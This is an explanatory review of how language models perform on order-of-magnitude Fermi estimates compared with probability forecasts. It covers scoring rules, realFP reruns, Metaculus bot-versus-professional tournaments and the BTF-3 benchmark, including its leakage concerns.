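# Language model accuracy on order-of-magnitude quantity estimates and on probability judgments

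## Quantity estimates, probability judgments and how each is scored

Language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, will answer almost any question that calls for a number. The number may be a quantity, such as how many people a heatwave will put in hospital or what a new power station will cost, or a probability, such as the chance that a bill passes before the summer. Researchers test these two kinds of answer with different questions and score them with different formulas, so whether models deserve more trust on probabilities than on quantities depends partly on the scoring.

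### Fermi estimates

A Fermi estimate is a rough estimate of an unknown quantity, usually built from a few simpler factors and meant to give the right power of ten. It is named after the physicist Enrico Fermi, who liked to give his students such problems. The standard example is the number of piano tuners in Chicago, which NASA's *Fermi's Piano Tuner Problem* estimates starting from the city's population of about 3 million. At four people per family, Chicago has 750,000 families, and if one family in five owns a piano, it has 150,000 pianos. A tuner who services four pianos a day, five days a week, fifty weeks a year services 1,000 pianos a year. If each piano needs tuning once a year (an assumption NASA leaves unstated), Chicago has work for about 150 tuners.

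NASA expects this answer to be off by a factor of two or three at most, and certainly by less than ten. That may be optimistic, because the same steps give about 38 tuners if one family in twenty owns a piano. Still, the method tends to be more accurate than its weakest guess would suggest, because some factors are too high and others too low, so the errors partly cancel. Suppose an estimate multiplies nine factors, each typically wrong by a factor of two. If all nine errors run in the same direction, as when an estimator guesses low at every step, the product is off by a factor of 512. If the errors are independent, the typical error on a logarithmic scale grows only with the square root of the number of factors, and the product is typically off by a factor of about 8.

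In *How Much Coffee Was Consumed During EMNLP 2019?*, Kalyan, Kumar and colleagues (2021) proposed Fermi problems as a test for AI and collected 928 of them from web pages, quizzes and science contests. They point out that Fermi problems usually break down into smaller Fermi problems. To estimate how many dump trucks would be needed to carry away Mount Everest, one needs the volumes of a truck and the mountain, and estimating the mountain's volume probably means treating it as a cone. Another solver might start from Mount Rainier and estimate how many Rainiers fit into Everest. Few of these questions have an exact answer, so graders compare a model's estimate with a reference answer that is often approximate too.

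### Three kinds of answer

A probability judgment states how likely something is. Many tests of models' probability judgments come from forecasting, and one large source is the online forecasting platform Metaculus. Its FutureEval tournaments put the same questions to AI forecasting programs ("bots") and professional human forecasters ("Pros"). For binary questions, forecasters give the probability that the answer is yes. One such question in spring 2026 was whether the AI company Anthropic would be a designated supply chain risk on May 1, and the answer turned out to be yes. For numeric questions, such as the average US price of regular gasoline in April 2026, forecasters spread their probability over the whole range of possible values. The platform scores that distribution against the actual figure, which in this case was $4.103 a gallon.

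Numeric questions and Fermi estimates both concern a quantity, but they call for different kinds of answer. Another question from the same tournament was how many vehicles Tesla would deliver worldwide in the first quarter of 2026. Some invented answers show the possible forms. "About 350,000" is a single best number, which doesn't indicate how far off it might be. "Between 300,000 and 400,000, with 90% confidence" is an interval, and a full distribution would add how likely each part of the range is. "There is a 70% chance of more than 330,000" is the probability of an event. A model could give a good single number but a bad interval if it estimates Tesla's size fairly well but misjudges how far off its estimate might be.

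Most Fermi questions concern settled facts, and a model's training data may include the answer or the facts needed to estimate it. Forecasting questions concern the future, and Metaculus considers it a strength of its tests that nobody knows the answers when the models make their forecasts.

### Why quantity errors go on a logarithmic scale

If the true value is 300, estimates of 3,000 and 30 are both wrong by a factor of ten, but the first misses by 2,700 and the second by only 270. Using percentages doesn't help much, because the high estimate is 900% too large, while no positive estimate can be more than 100% too small.

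Plain differences also can't be meaningfully averaged across questions whose answers differ greatly in size. Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Overconfident*, introduced FermiEval, a benchmark of 1,000 estimation questions from the Science Olympiad, an American school competition. One question is how many pennies would cover Pennsylvania (about 10¹³), and another is the force on a tennis ball during a 120 mph serve (about 10³ newtons). If the grader averaged plain differences, a 1% miss on the pennies would outweigh any plausible miss on the tennis ball.

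Researchers get round this by comparing logarithms:

order-of-magnitude error = log₁₀(estimate / true value)

If the true value is 300, an estimate of 3,000 has an error of 1, an estimate of 30 has an error of −1, and an estimate of 600 has an error of about 0.3. The average of the signed errors shows whether a model tends to overestimate or underestimate. Large errors in opposite directions can cancel out, as 1 and −1 average to zero, so the size of a typical error has to be calculated from the absolute values.

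Kalyan and colleagues turned this error into a mark between 0 and 1. They took their rule from Fermi contests at Science Olympiads, where an answer in the right order of magnitude earns full points and each order of magnitude beyond that costs a third. Their version smooths out the steps:

fp-score = max(0, 1 − |log₁₀(estimate / true value)| / 3)

The estimate of 3,000 for a true value of 300 scores 2/3, and an estimate of twice the true value scores 0.90. All estimates off by a factor of 1,000 or more score zero, so an average fp-score cannot be converted back into an average error. The trivial strategy of answering 1,000 every time scores 0.22 on the real-world test questions.

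The fp-score also doesn't depend on how the model reached its answer. One test question is how many people are in the air over Europe at any moment. T5, an older Google language model that Kalyan and colleagues had trained on such problems, multiplied a guess of 10,000 people in the air by a guess of 10 "stations in Europe" to get 100,000. The reference answer was 85,090, so T5 scored 0.98.

### Scoring a probability

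For binary questions the most common measure is the Brier score:

Brier score = (stated probability − outcome)²

The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 80% scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it does not. According to the University of Virginia Library's *A Brief on Brier Scores*, someone who answers 50% to every question scores 0.25, so a forecaster whose average is above 0.25 would have scored better by answering 50% every time.

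The Brier score has more than one version. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) adds the squared errors for "yes" and "no", then flips the sign so that higher is better. This gives the 80% forecast a score of −0.08. Brier scores from two papers are directly comparable only if both papers use the same version.

The Brier score is a *proper* scoring rule, which means that forecasters get their best expected score by stating the probability they believe. If someone thinks an event has an 80% chance, saying 80% gives an expected Brier score of 0.16, while rounding up to 100% gives a worse 0.20. Some rules that look sensible are not proper. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* discusses a rule that awards a score equal to the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. When the question is whether a fair die will come up six, an exaggerated answer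 of 5% earns a higher average score under this rule than the honest answer of 17% (0.80 versus 0.72).

### Scoring an interval or a distribution

The simplest check on a set of intervals is to count how many of them contain the truth:

coverage = intervals that contain the true value / all intervals

If a model attaches 90% confidence to each interval, its coverage should be close to 90%. Coverage is easy to cheat, though. A model could give nine absurdly wide intervals and one absurdly narrow one, and hit 90% without telling anybody anything. The Winkler interval score, after the statistician Robert Winkler, deals with this by charging for width as well as for misses:

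Winkler interval score = (U − L) + (2/α) × (distance from the true value to the interval)

Here L and U are the ends of the interval, the distance is zero if the interval contains the true value, and α is the allowed chance of a miss, which is 0.1 for a 90% interval. Lower scores are better. Epstein and colleagues apply the score to powers of ten. Suppose a model gives a 90% interval of exponents from 3 to 5 (1,000 to 100,000) and the true exponent is 6. The interval is 2 wide and misses by 1, and the penalty rate is 2/0.1 = 20, so the score is 2 + 20 = 22. An interval from 3 to 6 would have scored 3, and even one from −10 to 10 would have scored 20, which is still better than the narrow interval that missed. At 99% confidence the penalty rate rises to 200 and the original interval would score 202, so Winkler scores for different confidence levels are not comparable.

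Gneiting and Raftery ran a simulation that shows why coverage alone is not enough to judge intervals. They compared three ways of making 95% intervals for the next value of an artificial random series. All three had almost perfect coverage, between 94.98% and 95.08%, but their interval scores, with the sign flipped so that lower is better, were 9.55, 10.64 and 16.09. The method with the narrowest intervals on average came second, because its intervals shrank to a single point when the series was hardest to predict.

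For a full distribution, the ranked probability score extends the Brier score:

ranked probability score = Σₖ (Fₖ − Oₖ)²

Fₖ is the stated probability that the quantity lies at or below threshold k. Oₖ is 1 if it does and 0 if it does not. Each term is the Brier score of one yes-or-no question, so the rule treats a distribution as a set of threshold probabilities. Where the quantity can take any value, an integral replaces the sum. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025) gives this continuous form, with y for the true value:

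continuous ranked probability score = ∫ (F(x) − 1{y ≤ x})² dx

The term 1{y ≤ x} is 1 once the threshold x has reached the true value and 0 before that.

Suppose a model puts 20% on an exponent of 3, 60% on 4 and 20% on 5. If the true exponent is 4, the ranked probability score is 0.2² + 0.2² = 0.08. If it is 5, the score is 0.2² + 0.8² = 0.68. If it is 6, the threshold at 5 adds a full point, making the score 1.68. The penalty grows with distance from the truth, as it should for a quantity. Gneiting and Raftery note that if a forecaster puts all the probability on one number, the score is the absolute distance between that number and the truth. For exponents, this distance is the absolute order-of-magnitude error, so single numbers and distributions can be scored on the same scale.

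### Calibration and accuracy

Calibration is how closely a forecaster's stated confidence matches how often the forecaster is right. When a calibrated forecaster gives events a 70% chance, about 70% of them happen. For intervals, calibration means that coverage, the share of intervals that contain the true value, matches the stated confidence.

Calibration is different from accuracy. Metaculus reports that 33% of the binary questions in the spring 2026 tournament resolved yes. A bot that answered 33% to every one of them would have had perfect calibration but a Brier score of about 0.22, barely better than the 0.25 it would have got by always answering 50%. A bot that answered 60% for everything that went on to happen and 40% for everything that didn't would be poorly calibrated, because its probabilities would be far too close to 50%. But it would have a better Brier score, 0.16, and its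 forecasts would be much more useful.

Gneiting and Raftery use the word *sharpness* for how concentrated a forecast is, and say that forecasters should aim to be as sharp as possible while staying calibrated. The bot that always says 33% is calibrated but not sharp.

A good score on a proper rule does not establish calibration either. *Rewarding Honesty vs Rewarding Accuracy* (Cooke, 2022) gives the example of an expert who puts the chance of heads at one half for each of 100 coin tosses. Under the usual proper rules, the expert's total score is the same whether the coin lands heads 50 times or 100 times, even though the stated probabilities were plainly wrong in the second case. Detecting the error requires grouping the forecasts by stated probability and counting the outcomes.

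### Head-to-head scores

Metaculus compares bots with people through a head-to-head score, which builds on the logarithm of the probability that each side gave to what happened. For a binary question that resolves yes, the formula is:

head-to-head score = 100 × ln(bots' probability / Pros' probability)

If the question resolves no, the score uses the probabilities of no instead. A score of zero means the bots and the Pros were equally accurate, and a negative score means the bots did worse. Suppose the bots assign an event a probability of 80% and the Pros assign it 90%. If the event happens, the bots score −12. If it doesn't, they score +69, because they gave the correct outcome 20% and the Pros gave it 10%. Logarithmic scores penalize confident mistakes much more heavily than the Brier score does, and a few such mistakes can decide a comparison.

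Each side enters as a team. Metaculus picks the ten bots with the best results on questions that the Pros do not see, so a bot cannot make the team through luck on the shared questions. It then takes the median of each team's probabilities on binary questions and averages the distributions on numeric ones. The reported score is the mean over all shared questions, of which there were 99 in spring 2026. In the most recent tournament the bots' mean was −0.26, and Wilson (2026) found in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that chance could easily explain the difference from zero. In the second quarter of 2025 their mean was −20.03. On a binary question, a score of −20 means the bots gave the actual outcome about 18% less probability than the Pros did.

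For numeric questions, Metaculus bases the score on the height of the forecaster's probability curve at the true value, because the probability of any exact value on a continuous scale is zero. Unlike the ranked probability score, this gives no credit for being close. Suppose the gasoline price turns out to be $4.103, and two forecasters submitted very narrow curves, one centred on $4.00 and the other on $3.00. Both get the same score, because the only thing either curve has at $4.103 is the thin uniform layer that Metaculus adds to every curve to prevent extreme scores.

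Numeric questions on Metaculus also have a lower and an upper bound, and forecasters mostly work between them. Metaculus rejects forecasts that put almost no probability inside the bounds, and acknowledges that bots are therefore not penalized for their worst numeric answers. (The website stops human forecasters from making such forecasts too.) The bounds also indicate roughly how large the answer should be, which a Fermi question leaves open. A good head-to-head score on numeric questions is therefore weak evidence that a bot would find the right power of ten without such bounds.

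One view is that language models judge probabilities well but estimate quantities poorly, and can be off by orders of magnitude. A second view is that this was true of older models but the gap has since closed. A third is that nobody can say which skill is better without first specifying the questions, the form of the answer and the scoring rule.

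## The view that models are good at probabilities and poor at quantities

The evidence that language models are poor at quantities comes mostly from one benchmark, realFP, a set of 928 Fermi problems that Kalyan and colleagues published in 2021. The best score on it has nearly doubled since then, but in a May 2026 run, half of a frontier model's answers were still off by a factor of six or more.

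### The realFP benchmark

For each question, Kalyan and colleagues had expert annotators write down the facts it needs and a short program that computes the answer from them. One question is how many litres of water a school uses each week. The annotators assumed 516 students who each use 18 litres a day, and multiplied by seven days, counting weekends as school days, to get 65,016 litres. Other questions are how many jelly beans fill a bucket (about 5,600 in the answer key) and how many cigarettes people have smoked throughout history (about 10¹⁵). A typical solution has two sub-questions, but some have as many as ten.

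Kalyan and colleagues used 185 questions for training and 558 others for testing. After training, T5's direct answers to the test questions had an average fp-score of 0.21, just below the 0.22 for answering 1,000 every time. Their best system, a small neural network that turned each question into a number without writing out any reasoning, scored 0.32. T5 estimated the number of cigarettes ever smoked at 100 by multiplying 10 cigarettes a year by 10 years.

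### GPT-3.5 and GPT-4

The first GPT results were hardly better. In *Navigating the Fermi Multiverse*, Rahgouy, Babaei Giglou and colleagues (2023) gave the models only the question. GPT-3.5 scored 0.29, and GPT-4 scored 0.22, no better than the constant guess. They also asked GPT-3.5 to answer with a program in realFP's own notation. Even after five examples, only 58% of its programs ran, and the rest scored zero.

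In *LLM evaluation on Fermi estimation tasks*, the GitHub user sonofhypnos suspected that this notation was lowering the models' scores and had GPT-4 Turbo write ordinary Python instead. The model averaged about 0.57 on 100 of the questions.

In *LLM for Complex Reasoning Task*, Liu, Villarreal and colleagues (2025) ran almost the whole test set on three models with prompts of varying detail. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored between 0.40 and 0.42, Llama 3 70B between 0.44 and 0.47, and GPT-4 Turbo between 0.47 and 0.50. GPT-3.5's score is well above its 0.29 in the 2023 study, and GPT-4 Turbo's is below what sonofhypnos got from it. Different model versions and question samples may explain some of this, but how the questions are asked clearly affects the scores, so small differences between models tested by different people mean little.

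Liu and colleagues also had GPT-3.5 sort the questions into clear ones, such as what fraction of the sun's energy output reaches the Earth, and vague or unusual ones, such as how many golf balls dropped into the oceans would put all land under water. With the most detailed prompts, GPT-3.5 scored 0.50 on the clear questions and 0.35 on the others. GPT-4 Turbo also did better on the clear questions, scoring 0.57. Its published score on the others, 0.499, can't be right, because the two scores would then average 0.53 and its overall score was 0.50. The overall score implies about 0.44 on the others.

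### Sentinel's rerun in 2026

For *REALFP* (2026), Sentinel reran 557 test questions on a model it describes only as "a frontier LLM", while preparing its own Fermi benchmark. Sentinel gave the model no worked examples and required it to show its reasoning. The model's mean fp-score was 0.606 and its median was 0.737.

A median score of 0.737 means a median error of 0.79 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 6. The fp-score's cap at a factor of 1,000 doesn't affect this figure, because the median doesn't depend on how bad the worst answers are.

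The mean of 0.606 corresponds to an error of 1.18 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 15, but this figure is rough. The cap lowers it, because an answer off by a factor of a million counts as off by a factor of a thousand. Questions without a usable answer raise it, because they also score zero. The errors are certainly very uneven. The better half of the scores are all 0.737 or higher, so the worse half can average at most 0.475, which corresponds to a factor of nearly 40.

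One question from Sentinel (2026), the new benchmark, illustrates a miss by a factor of six. What fraction of the Grand Canyon would the world's annual concrete production fill? Sentinel's checked answer starts from about 4.1 billion tonnes of cement a year. At about 350 kg of cement per cubic metre of concrete, that makes nearly 12 cubic kilometres of concrete, which would fill about 0.3% of the canyon's 4,170 cubic kilometres.

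The model that Sentinel tested (again unnamed) used a sound method and got the canyon's volume nearly right. Nearly all of its error came from recalling 4 to 5 billion tonnes as the production figure for concrete, when that is about right for cement. Cement is only about a seventh of concrete by weight, so the model ended up with less than 2 cubic kilometres of concrete and an answer of about 0.05%.

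On realFP, the scores also vary with the size of the correct answer. The last column gives the average error for each mean score, using the same rough conversion as above.

| Right answer | Questions | Mean fp-score | Average error (factor) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Below 1 | 53 | 0.391 | 67 |
| 1 to 1,000 | 156 | 0.671 | 10 |
| 1,000 to 1 million | 146 | 0.659 | 11 |
| 1 million to 1 billion | 97 | 0.618 | 14 |
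| Above 1 billion | 105 | 0.530 | 26 |

The very low score for answers below one may not be real. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (Fortuna and Bertalanič, 2026) reports that only 529 of the 557 questions have a positive, finite number in the answer key. The fp-score uses a logarithm, so it is undefined for the other 28, but Sentinel includes all 557 questions in its size groups. If all 28 were in the group below one and scored zero, the other 25 questions in that group would average 0.83, which would make it the best group in the table instead of the worst. This problem affects the decline among very large answers less, if at all.

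### From the scores to the view

The simplest argument for the view rests on two results. A frontier model misses half of its quantities by a factor of six or more, while a team of the best bots forecasts about as accurately as professional forecasters. Both results are evidence, but they come from different tests that measure accuracy differently. Kalyan and colleagues left questions about probability and risk out of realFP, so the benchmark cannot be used to compare the two skills. The published realFP results also include no human scores. In this argument, "good" at probabilities means as accurate as professionals, while "poor" at quantities means far from the answer key. A model could be far from the key and still do better than most people. sonofhypnos guesses that GPT-4 already makes better Fermi estimates than most people would in ten minutes, but bases this on informal tests with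 friends.

Defenders of the view can also explain why quantities should be harder. A probability has to lie between 0 and 1, and a forecaster who knows nothing can guarantee a Brier score of 0.25 by answering 50%. Quantity questions have no similarly safe answer, because the possible values can span many orders of magnitude. The answers in realFP run from 10⁻²⁹ to 10⁹⁰, and the middle half run from about 60 to about 40 million.

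This is mathematically correct, but it partly reflects the scales used. If the true chance of a disaster is one in a million and a model says one in a thousand, the model is off by three orders of magnitude. Yet if the disaster doesn't happen, the model's Brier score is 0.000001, which is almost perfect. For rare events, bounded scores may therefore hide the same kind of error that Fermi benchmarks are designed to detect.

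Another possible explanation is that errors accumulate over the several steps of a Fermi estimate. Sentinel's results are evidence against this. The model scored 0.608 on questions whose reference solution has at most two steps, 0.599 on those with three or four, and 0.602 on those with five or more. If each step added an independent error of the same size, going from two steps to five would make the typical error about 1.6 times as large, and the score would fall from 0.61 to about 0.4. The longest group has only 49 questions, so random variation could hide a drop of 0.1, but probably not one of 0.2. The model may also take more or fewer steps than the reference solution. Still, these results give no sign that long chains of reasoning are the main problem, and the error in the Grand Canyon answer came from a single fact.

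The explanation based on training data is the most speculative. Models learn from text that contains many explicit forecasts, such as betting odds and weather predictions, along with reports of what happened next. Rough estimates that someone later checked against the true figure are presumably much rarer. If so, a model would have had plenty of training in judging probabilities but little in estimating quantities.

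Some circumstantial evidence supports this view. Liu and colleagues note that public sets of Fermi questions are scarce. Squiggle AI is a tool in which language models write estimates as small programs. Its maker, Ozzie, reports that it cut the time for building an estimate from two or three hours to between 10 and 30 minutes, but has no quantitative measure of how good the estimates are, partly because the true cost-effectiveness of anything is so hard to establish. In an online discussion, *Is someone finetuning (or already finetuned) a system to be generally numerate*, researchers who had given a model extra training on forecasting say that it did significantly worse without that training. They hadn't tried the same with Fermi estimates but expected it to work.

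So practice does seem to help with forecasts, but that doesn't show that models miss quantities for lack of practice. Ordinary text is full of the populations, distances and prices used in Fermi estimates, and a model's training data contains far more of these than any person has seen. The lack-of-practice explanation would be fairly easy to test by training a model on a few thousand checked estimates and seeing whether it improves on new kinds of questions.

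### Wrong and ambiguous answer keys

A low fp-score means the model disagrees with the answer key, and the key is sometimes wrong. Kalyan and colleagues warned that the annotators' facts are not always accurate. One question asks how many lives a worldwide rule to wear face masks in public would save in an average year. The key adds all 7 million deaths from air pollution to 41,000 deaths from second-hand smoke, as if masks would prevent all of them. Another question asks how crowded the Earth would be if everyone who ever lived came back to life. The supplied facts are that 55 million people die each year and that humans have existed for 120,000 years. Multiplying the two gives 6.6 trillion dead, which is far too many because the population was much smaller for nearly all of that time.

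Estimates of how common such problems are vary widely. Liu and colleagues dropped only two questions for having an inaccurate key. sonofhypnos looked into GPT-4's low scores on a sample of ten questions and attributed five of them to the dataset. In two cases the key was confused, in one the question didn't specify a unit, and in two GPT-4's estimate was better than the reference answer. sonofhypnos concluded that GPT-4 had already reached the limit of what realFP can measure, but ten questions are weak evidence for that.

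Fortuna and Bertalanič checked the answer key more systematically in a study of 15 open-weight models. They flagged questions where the models roughly agreed with each other but differed from the key by at least 1.5 orders of magnitude, which were 29 of the 529 usable questions. They could check four of these against independent figures, and the models were right each time. Most of the others were badly posed. Leaving out all 29 only reduced the models' median error from 1.86 to 1.78 orders of magnitude. However, the check would miss an answer that is wrong by a factor of ten, and any wrong answer in the key to a question on which the models disagree.

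Wrong answer keys matter more for a strong model, because they account for a larger share of its remaining errors. Sentinel warns that wrong keys caused some of the low scores in its rerun, and asks reviewers to check those scores one by one. For a generous correction, suppose that the 28 questions without a usable key all scored zero and are dropped, and that all 29 suspect questions go from zero to a perfect score. The mean would rise from 0.606 to 0.69, which still corresponds to an average error of a factor of about 8. The problems found in the answer keys so far are therefore not enough to explain the scores. That conclusion would change if problems in the dataset caused most of the low scores, as they seemed to in sonofhypnos's small sample.

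### Missing facts and older models

Most of the tests described here also give the model only the question, while a person who needed an estimate for work would look things up. Rahgouy and colleagues tested models with the facts that the annotators used. GPT-4's score rose from 0.22 to 0.66, and GPT-3.5's rose from 0.29 to 0.72. With irrelevant facts mixed in, they scored 0.55 and 0.46, respectively.

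This suggests that much of the error comes from facts the models don't have or don't recall. But a search engine would help them less than this result implies, because the annotators' facts include the annotators' assumptions. A model told that the school has 516 students who each use 18 litres a day only has to multiply, and no search would turn up those two numbers. A search could well have corrected the figure for concrete in the Grand Canyon estimate, though.

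Finally, most of the evidence comes from old or small models. Results from GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 3, and from the small models that Epstein and colleagues tested on Science Olympiad questions, are weak evidence of what a model can do at the end of 2026. Fortuna and Bertalanič published in November 2026, but they tested models with at most 72 billion parameters and turned off extended reasoning. Sentinel's run is therefore the main evidence about frontier models, and it covers one unnamed model on one benchmark. The benchmark's questions and answers have been online since 2021, so the model may have seen some of them in training, in which case its score of 0.606 would overstate its ability.

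A test a year earlier, on other questions, gave a much better result. *Beyond Guesswork* (Abate, 2025) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave the right power of ten on about 60% of 158 Science Olympiad questions and was within one power on about 94%, which scores about 0.84 under the contest's rule. This evidence is weak because it comes from the blog of a company that sells AI tools, and the company's own AI system did the statistics and wrote the post. Two of the three prompts also gave the model a wrong conversion, using 25,000 as an example of 10⁵. The contest rule is also more lenient than the fp-score because it ignores errors within the right power of ten.

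Models' measured accuracy on quantities depends a good deal on the question set. A model from early 2025 did well on the Olympiad Fermi questions, while a frontier model from 2026 did much worse on realFP. The Olympiad questions may be easier. The 15 open-weight models also did better on them, with errors of more than a factor of 100 on 17–54% of Olympiad answers and 30–63% of realFP answers, depending on the model.

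## The view that the gap has closed

The view that the gap has closed is about the gap between models' skill with probabilities and their skill with quantities, but most of its evidence comes from contests between AI forecasters and professional human forecasters. In 2025, bots trailed the professionals by more on numeric questions than on yes-or-no questions. By spring 2026, they had nearly caught up on both. Because the same bots answered both kinds of question, these contests allow a comparison of the two skills that realFP does not.

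### The Metaculus tournaments by question type

In spring 2026, Metaculus had 173 bots forecast on 297 scored questions. It also gave 99 of these questions, picked largely at random, to ten Pros. The Pros had three days for each question and could see each other's forecasts and discuss them in the comments. The bots forecast in the last 90 minutes of that period, without access to the Pros' work. Metaculus then compared the Pros, as a team, with a team of the ten best bots.

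These bots do much more than pass a question to a chatbot. According to its maker, the winning bot, GreeneiBot2, runs several news and web searches in parallel and takes screenshots of the pages that will settle the question. It then gets forecasts from several models, builds a probability curve if the question is numeric, and combines the results of repeated runs.

Metaculus also sets multiple-choice questions, such as where March 2026 would rank among the warmest Marches on record. Forecasters divide their probability among the listed options. The table shows the bot team's mean head-to-head score against the Pros for each question type, with the number of questions in brackets. Metaculus published the 2025 figures in its analysis of that year's second quarter.

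| Question type | Second quarter of 2025 | Spring 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Binary | −14.8 (55) | −2.51 (63) |
| Multiple-choice | −32.9 (17) | −5.02 (9) |
| Numeric | −23.2 (21) | +3.47 (21) |

The 2025 column fits the first view, because the bots were further behind the Pros on numeric questions than on binary ones. In spring 2026 the bots were slightly ahead of the Pros on numeric questions. They were still behind on binary questions, where they gave the actual outcome about 2.5% less probability than the Pros did, compared with about 14% less in 2025.

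But Metaculus gives no confidence interval for the numeric score, because it covers only 21 questions and the scores didn't look normally distributed, and it advises readers not to give the split much credence. Across all 99 questions in spring 2026, the 95% confidence interval extended 3.6 points either side of the mean. If numeric scores vary about as much as the others, the interval for the 21 numeric questions would extend about 8 points either side, from roughly −5 to +12. The bots may therefore have been somewhat worse than the Pros on numeric questions, and it's unclear whether they did better on those than on binary ones.

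The same calculation for 2025 gives about 19 points either side. The bots were probably worse than the Pros on numeric questions then, but not clearly worse than they were on binary questions. The most reliable finding is the improvement on numeric questions between the two tournaments, which was nearly 27 points, larger than chance would easily produce.

The +3.47 also leaves out the six of the 27 numeric questions that had a limited number of possible answers, such as how many aircraft Airbus would deliver in a month, on a scale from 0 to 150. Some bot makers had noticed that they could score more by putting all their probability on whole numbers, which produces a spiky curve that Metaculus calls a "porcupine distribution". People can't easily do this because they enter their forecasts by clicking on a screen. Metaculus therefore converts such questions to a format in which the trick gains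 nothing. The other published averages imply that the bots scored about +1 on these six, so including them would lower the numeric score to about +3.

Some of the improvement may have come from better prompts. Metaculus acknowledges that in the second quarter of 2025, the prompt for its own bots didn't mention the upper and lower bounds of numeric questions. A bot that isn't given the bounds can waste probability on values outside them, and three of Metaculus's bots were on the ten-bot team that quarter. Metaculus later improved how the prompt handles bounds, and by spring 2026 none of its own bots made the team.

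The way Metaculus combines forecasts may also favour the bots on numeric questions. It averages the team members' curves, and the average is usually wider than the individual curves. This helps a team whose members are overconfident and can hurt one whose members are already well calibrated. If individual bots give ranges that are too narrow and Pros mostly don't, averaging would correct the problem for the bot team, but someone asking a single model would still get a range that is too narrow.

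### Scores from 2024 to summer 2026

The bot team's overall scores were −11.3 and −8.9 in the last two quarters of 2024, fell to −17.7 and −20.03 in the first two quarters of 2025, and rose to −1.25 in spring 2026 and −0.26 in summer 2026.

The 2024 tournaments had only binary questions, and Metaculus introduced other types in early 2025. Metaculus suggests that this may explain the drop, but also that the Pros may have improved as they got used to working as a team. The new question types seem to explain about half of the drop, because the bots' overall score was about 10 points lower in the second quarter of 2025 than in 2024, but their score on binary questions was only about 5 points lower. That 5-point difference could be chance, because the 2024 scores are uncertain by about 10 points either way.

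Both 2026 scores are close to zero on average, but in spring the Pros scored better on 64% of the questions. The spring average came out nearly even because many of the bots' wins were by larger margins. Wilson found no significant change between spring and summer.

### The best ten bots and the rest

The near-tie with the Pros applies only to a small, selected group of bots. Wilson reports that a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08 against the Pros in summer 2026, and every team of 30 or more bots did worse than the top ten. The whole field was about as far behind the Pros as the best ten bots had been in the third quarter of 2024.

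Metaculus had seen a similar pattern in the spring. The top bot alone scored −4.51, while teams of two to ten scored around −2. Larger teams did worse, though the decline levelled off at around 50 bots. Combining forecasts helps when the bots make different mistakes, but many bots in the full field run weaker models, and these lower the team's score as it grows. Metaculus doesn't break down the larger teams' scores by question type, so it's unknown whether the weaker bots fall behind mainly on numeric questions.

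Individual bots have also been slower to catch up than the team. All ten Pros beat every bot in the second quarter of 2025, nine did in spring 2026, and four did in summer 2026.

This limitation may not last. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) estimates that general models such as ChatGPT and Claude are only about six months behind specialized forecasting systems and will match top human forecasters by the end of 2026. That estimate is for what Alexander calls traditional forecasting questions. Alexander says researchers still have to learn how well success on these questions carries over to other kinds.

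### BTF-3

Bench to the Future 3 (BTF-3), a benchmark from FutureSearch, a startup that sells AI forecasting, has a much larger set of 371 numeric questions, along with 2,015 binary ones. It uses "pastcasting", in which models forecast events whose outcomes are already known, with access only to web pages saved before a cutoff date. The questions date from late April and May 2026, and the evaluations ran from June to August. FutureSearch scores the binary questions with the Brier score and the numeric ones with a normalized ranked probability score, so lower is better in both columns.

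| System | Binary | Numeric |
| --- | --- | --- |
| FutureSearch's own agent | 0.112 | 0.123 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.116 | 0.128 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.130 | 0.135 |
| GPT-6 Astra (low effort) | 0.137 | 0.130 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (medium effort) | 0.139 | 0.134 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 0.136 | 0.150 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.139 | 0.146 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 0.146 | 0.155 |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.147 | 0.152 |

No system's two scores differ by more than 0.014, and the two OpenAI models have better scores on numeric questions than on binary ones. These results fit the view that the gap has closed, but they don't establish similar skill because the two columns may not be comparable. A forecaster who knows nothing can get 0.25 on binary questions, but the equivalent score on numeric questions depends on how FutureSearch normalizes them. Suppose it averages the squared errors over thresholds spaced evenly across a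 fixed range, and the true values are equally likely to fall anywhere in that range. A forecaster who spreads the probability evenly over the range would then score about 0.17 on average. On that assumption, Claude Opus 5's score would be 54% below the know-nothing score on binary questions but only 23% below it on numeric ones. Other ways of normalizing would give different percentages for numeric questions.

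Comparing systems within each column avoids this problem. The order is much the same in both, with FutureSearch's agent and Claude Opus 5 at the top and the two GLM models at the bottom, so systems that are good at one kind of question are generally good at the other. Still, a model's binary score is only a rough guide to its numeric score. Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 and GPT-6 Astra are almost level on binary questions, but Astra is well ahead on numeric ones.

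BTF-3 also can't show whether a gap has narrowed over time. The leaderboard for its predecessor, BTF-2, gives only Brier scores, on 1,417 questions. Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score of any single model, 0.130.

### Leaks and conflicts of interest in BTF-3

With pastcasting, the answer may already be in a system's training data or on a page that the search should have excluded. This concern is most obvious for Claude Opus 5, because its training data runs to May 2026, when many of the questions begin. FutureSearch tested it on five events from that month, including the Kentucky Derby and the Eurovision Song Contest, and it got all five wrong. Its lead over other models was no greater on questions settled soon after its training ended, and it made fewer near-certain forecasts than most of them. These checks make it unlikely that the model had memorized many outcomes. FutureSearch acknowledges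 that having more news from early 2026 in its training data may still have helped the model search better.

The search system is another possible source of leaks. For BTF-2, FutureSearch ran each query through a live search engine and kept only the pages it had saved copies of. Wang, Wang and Deng (2026), in *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows*, point out that the order of the remaining results still comes from the live search, so a page that became prominent because of later events could appear near the top. Wang and colleagues offer a rival benchmark, but FutureSearch's developers also acknowledge this possibility. If BTF-3 uses the same search method, the leak would probably reveal more about whether something happened than about an exact figure, and so would improve binary scores more than numeric ones.

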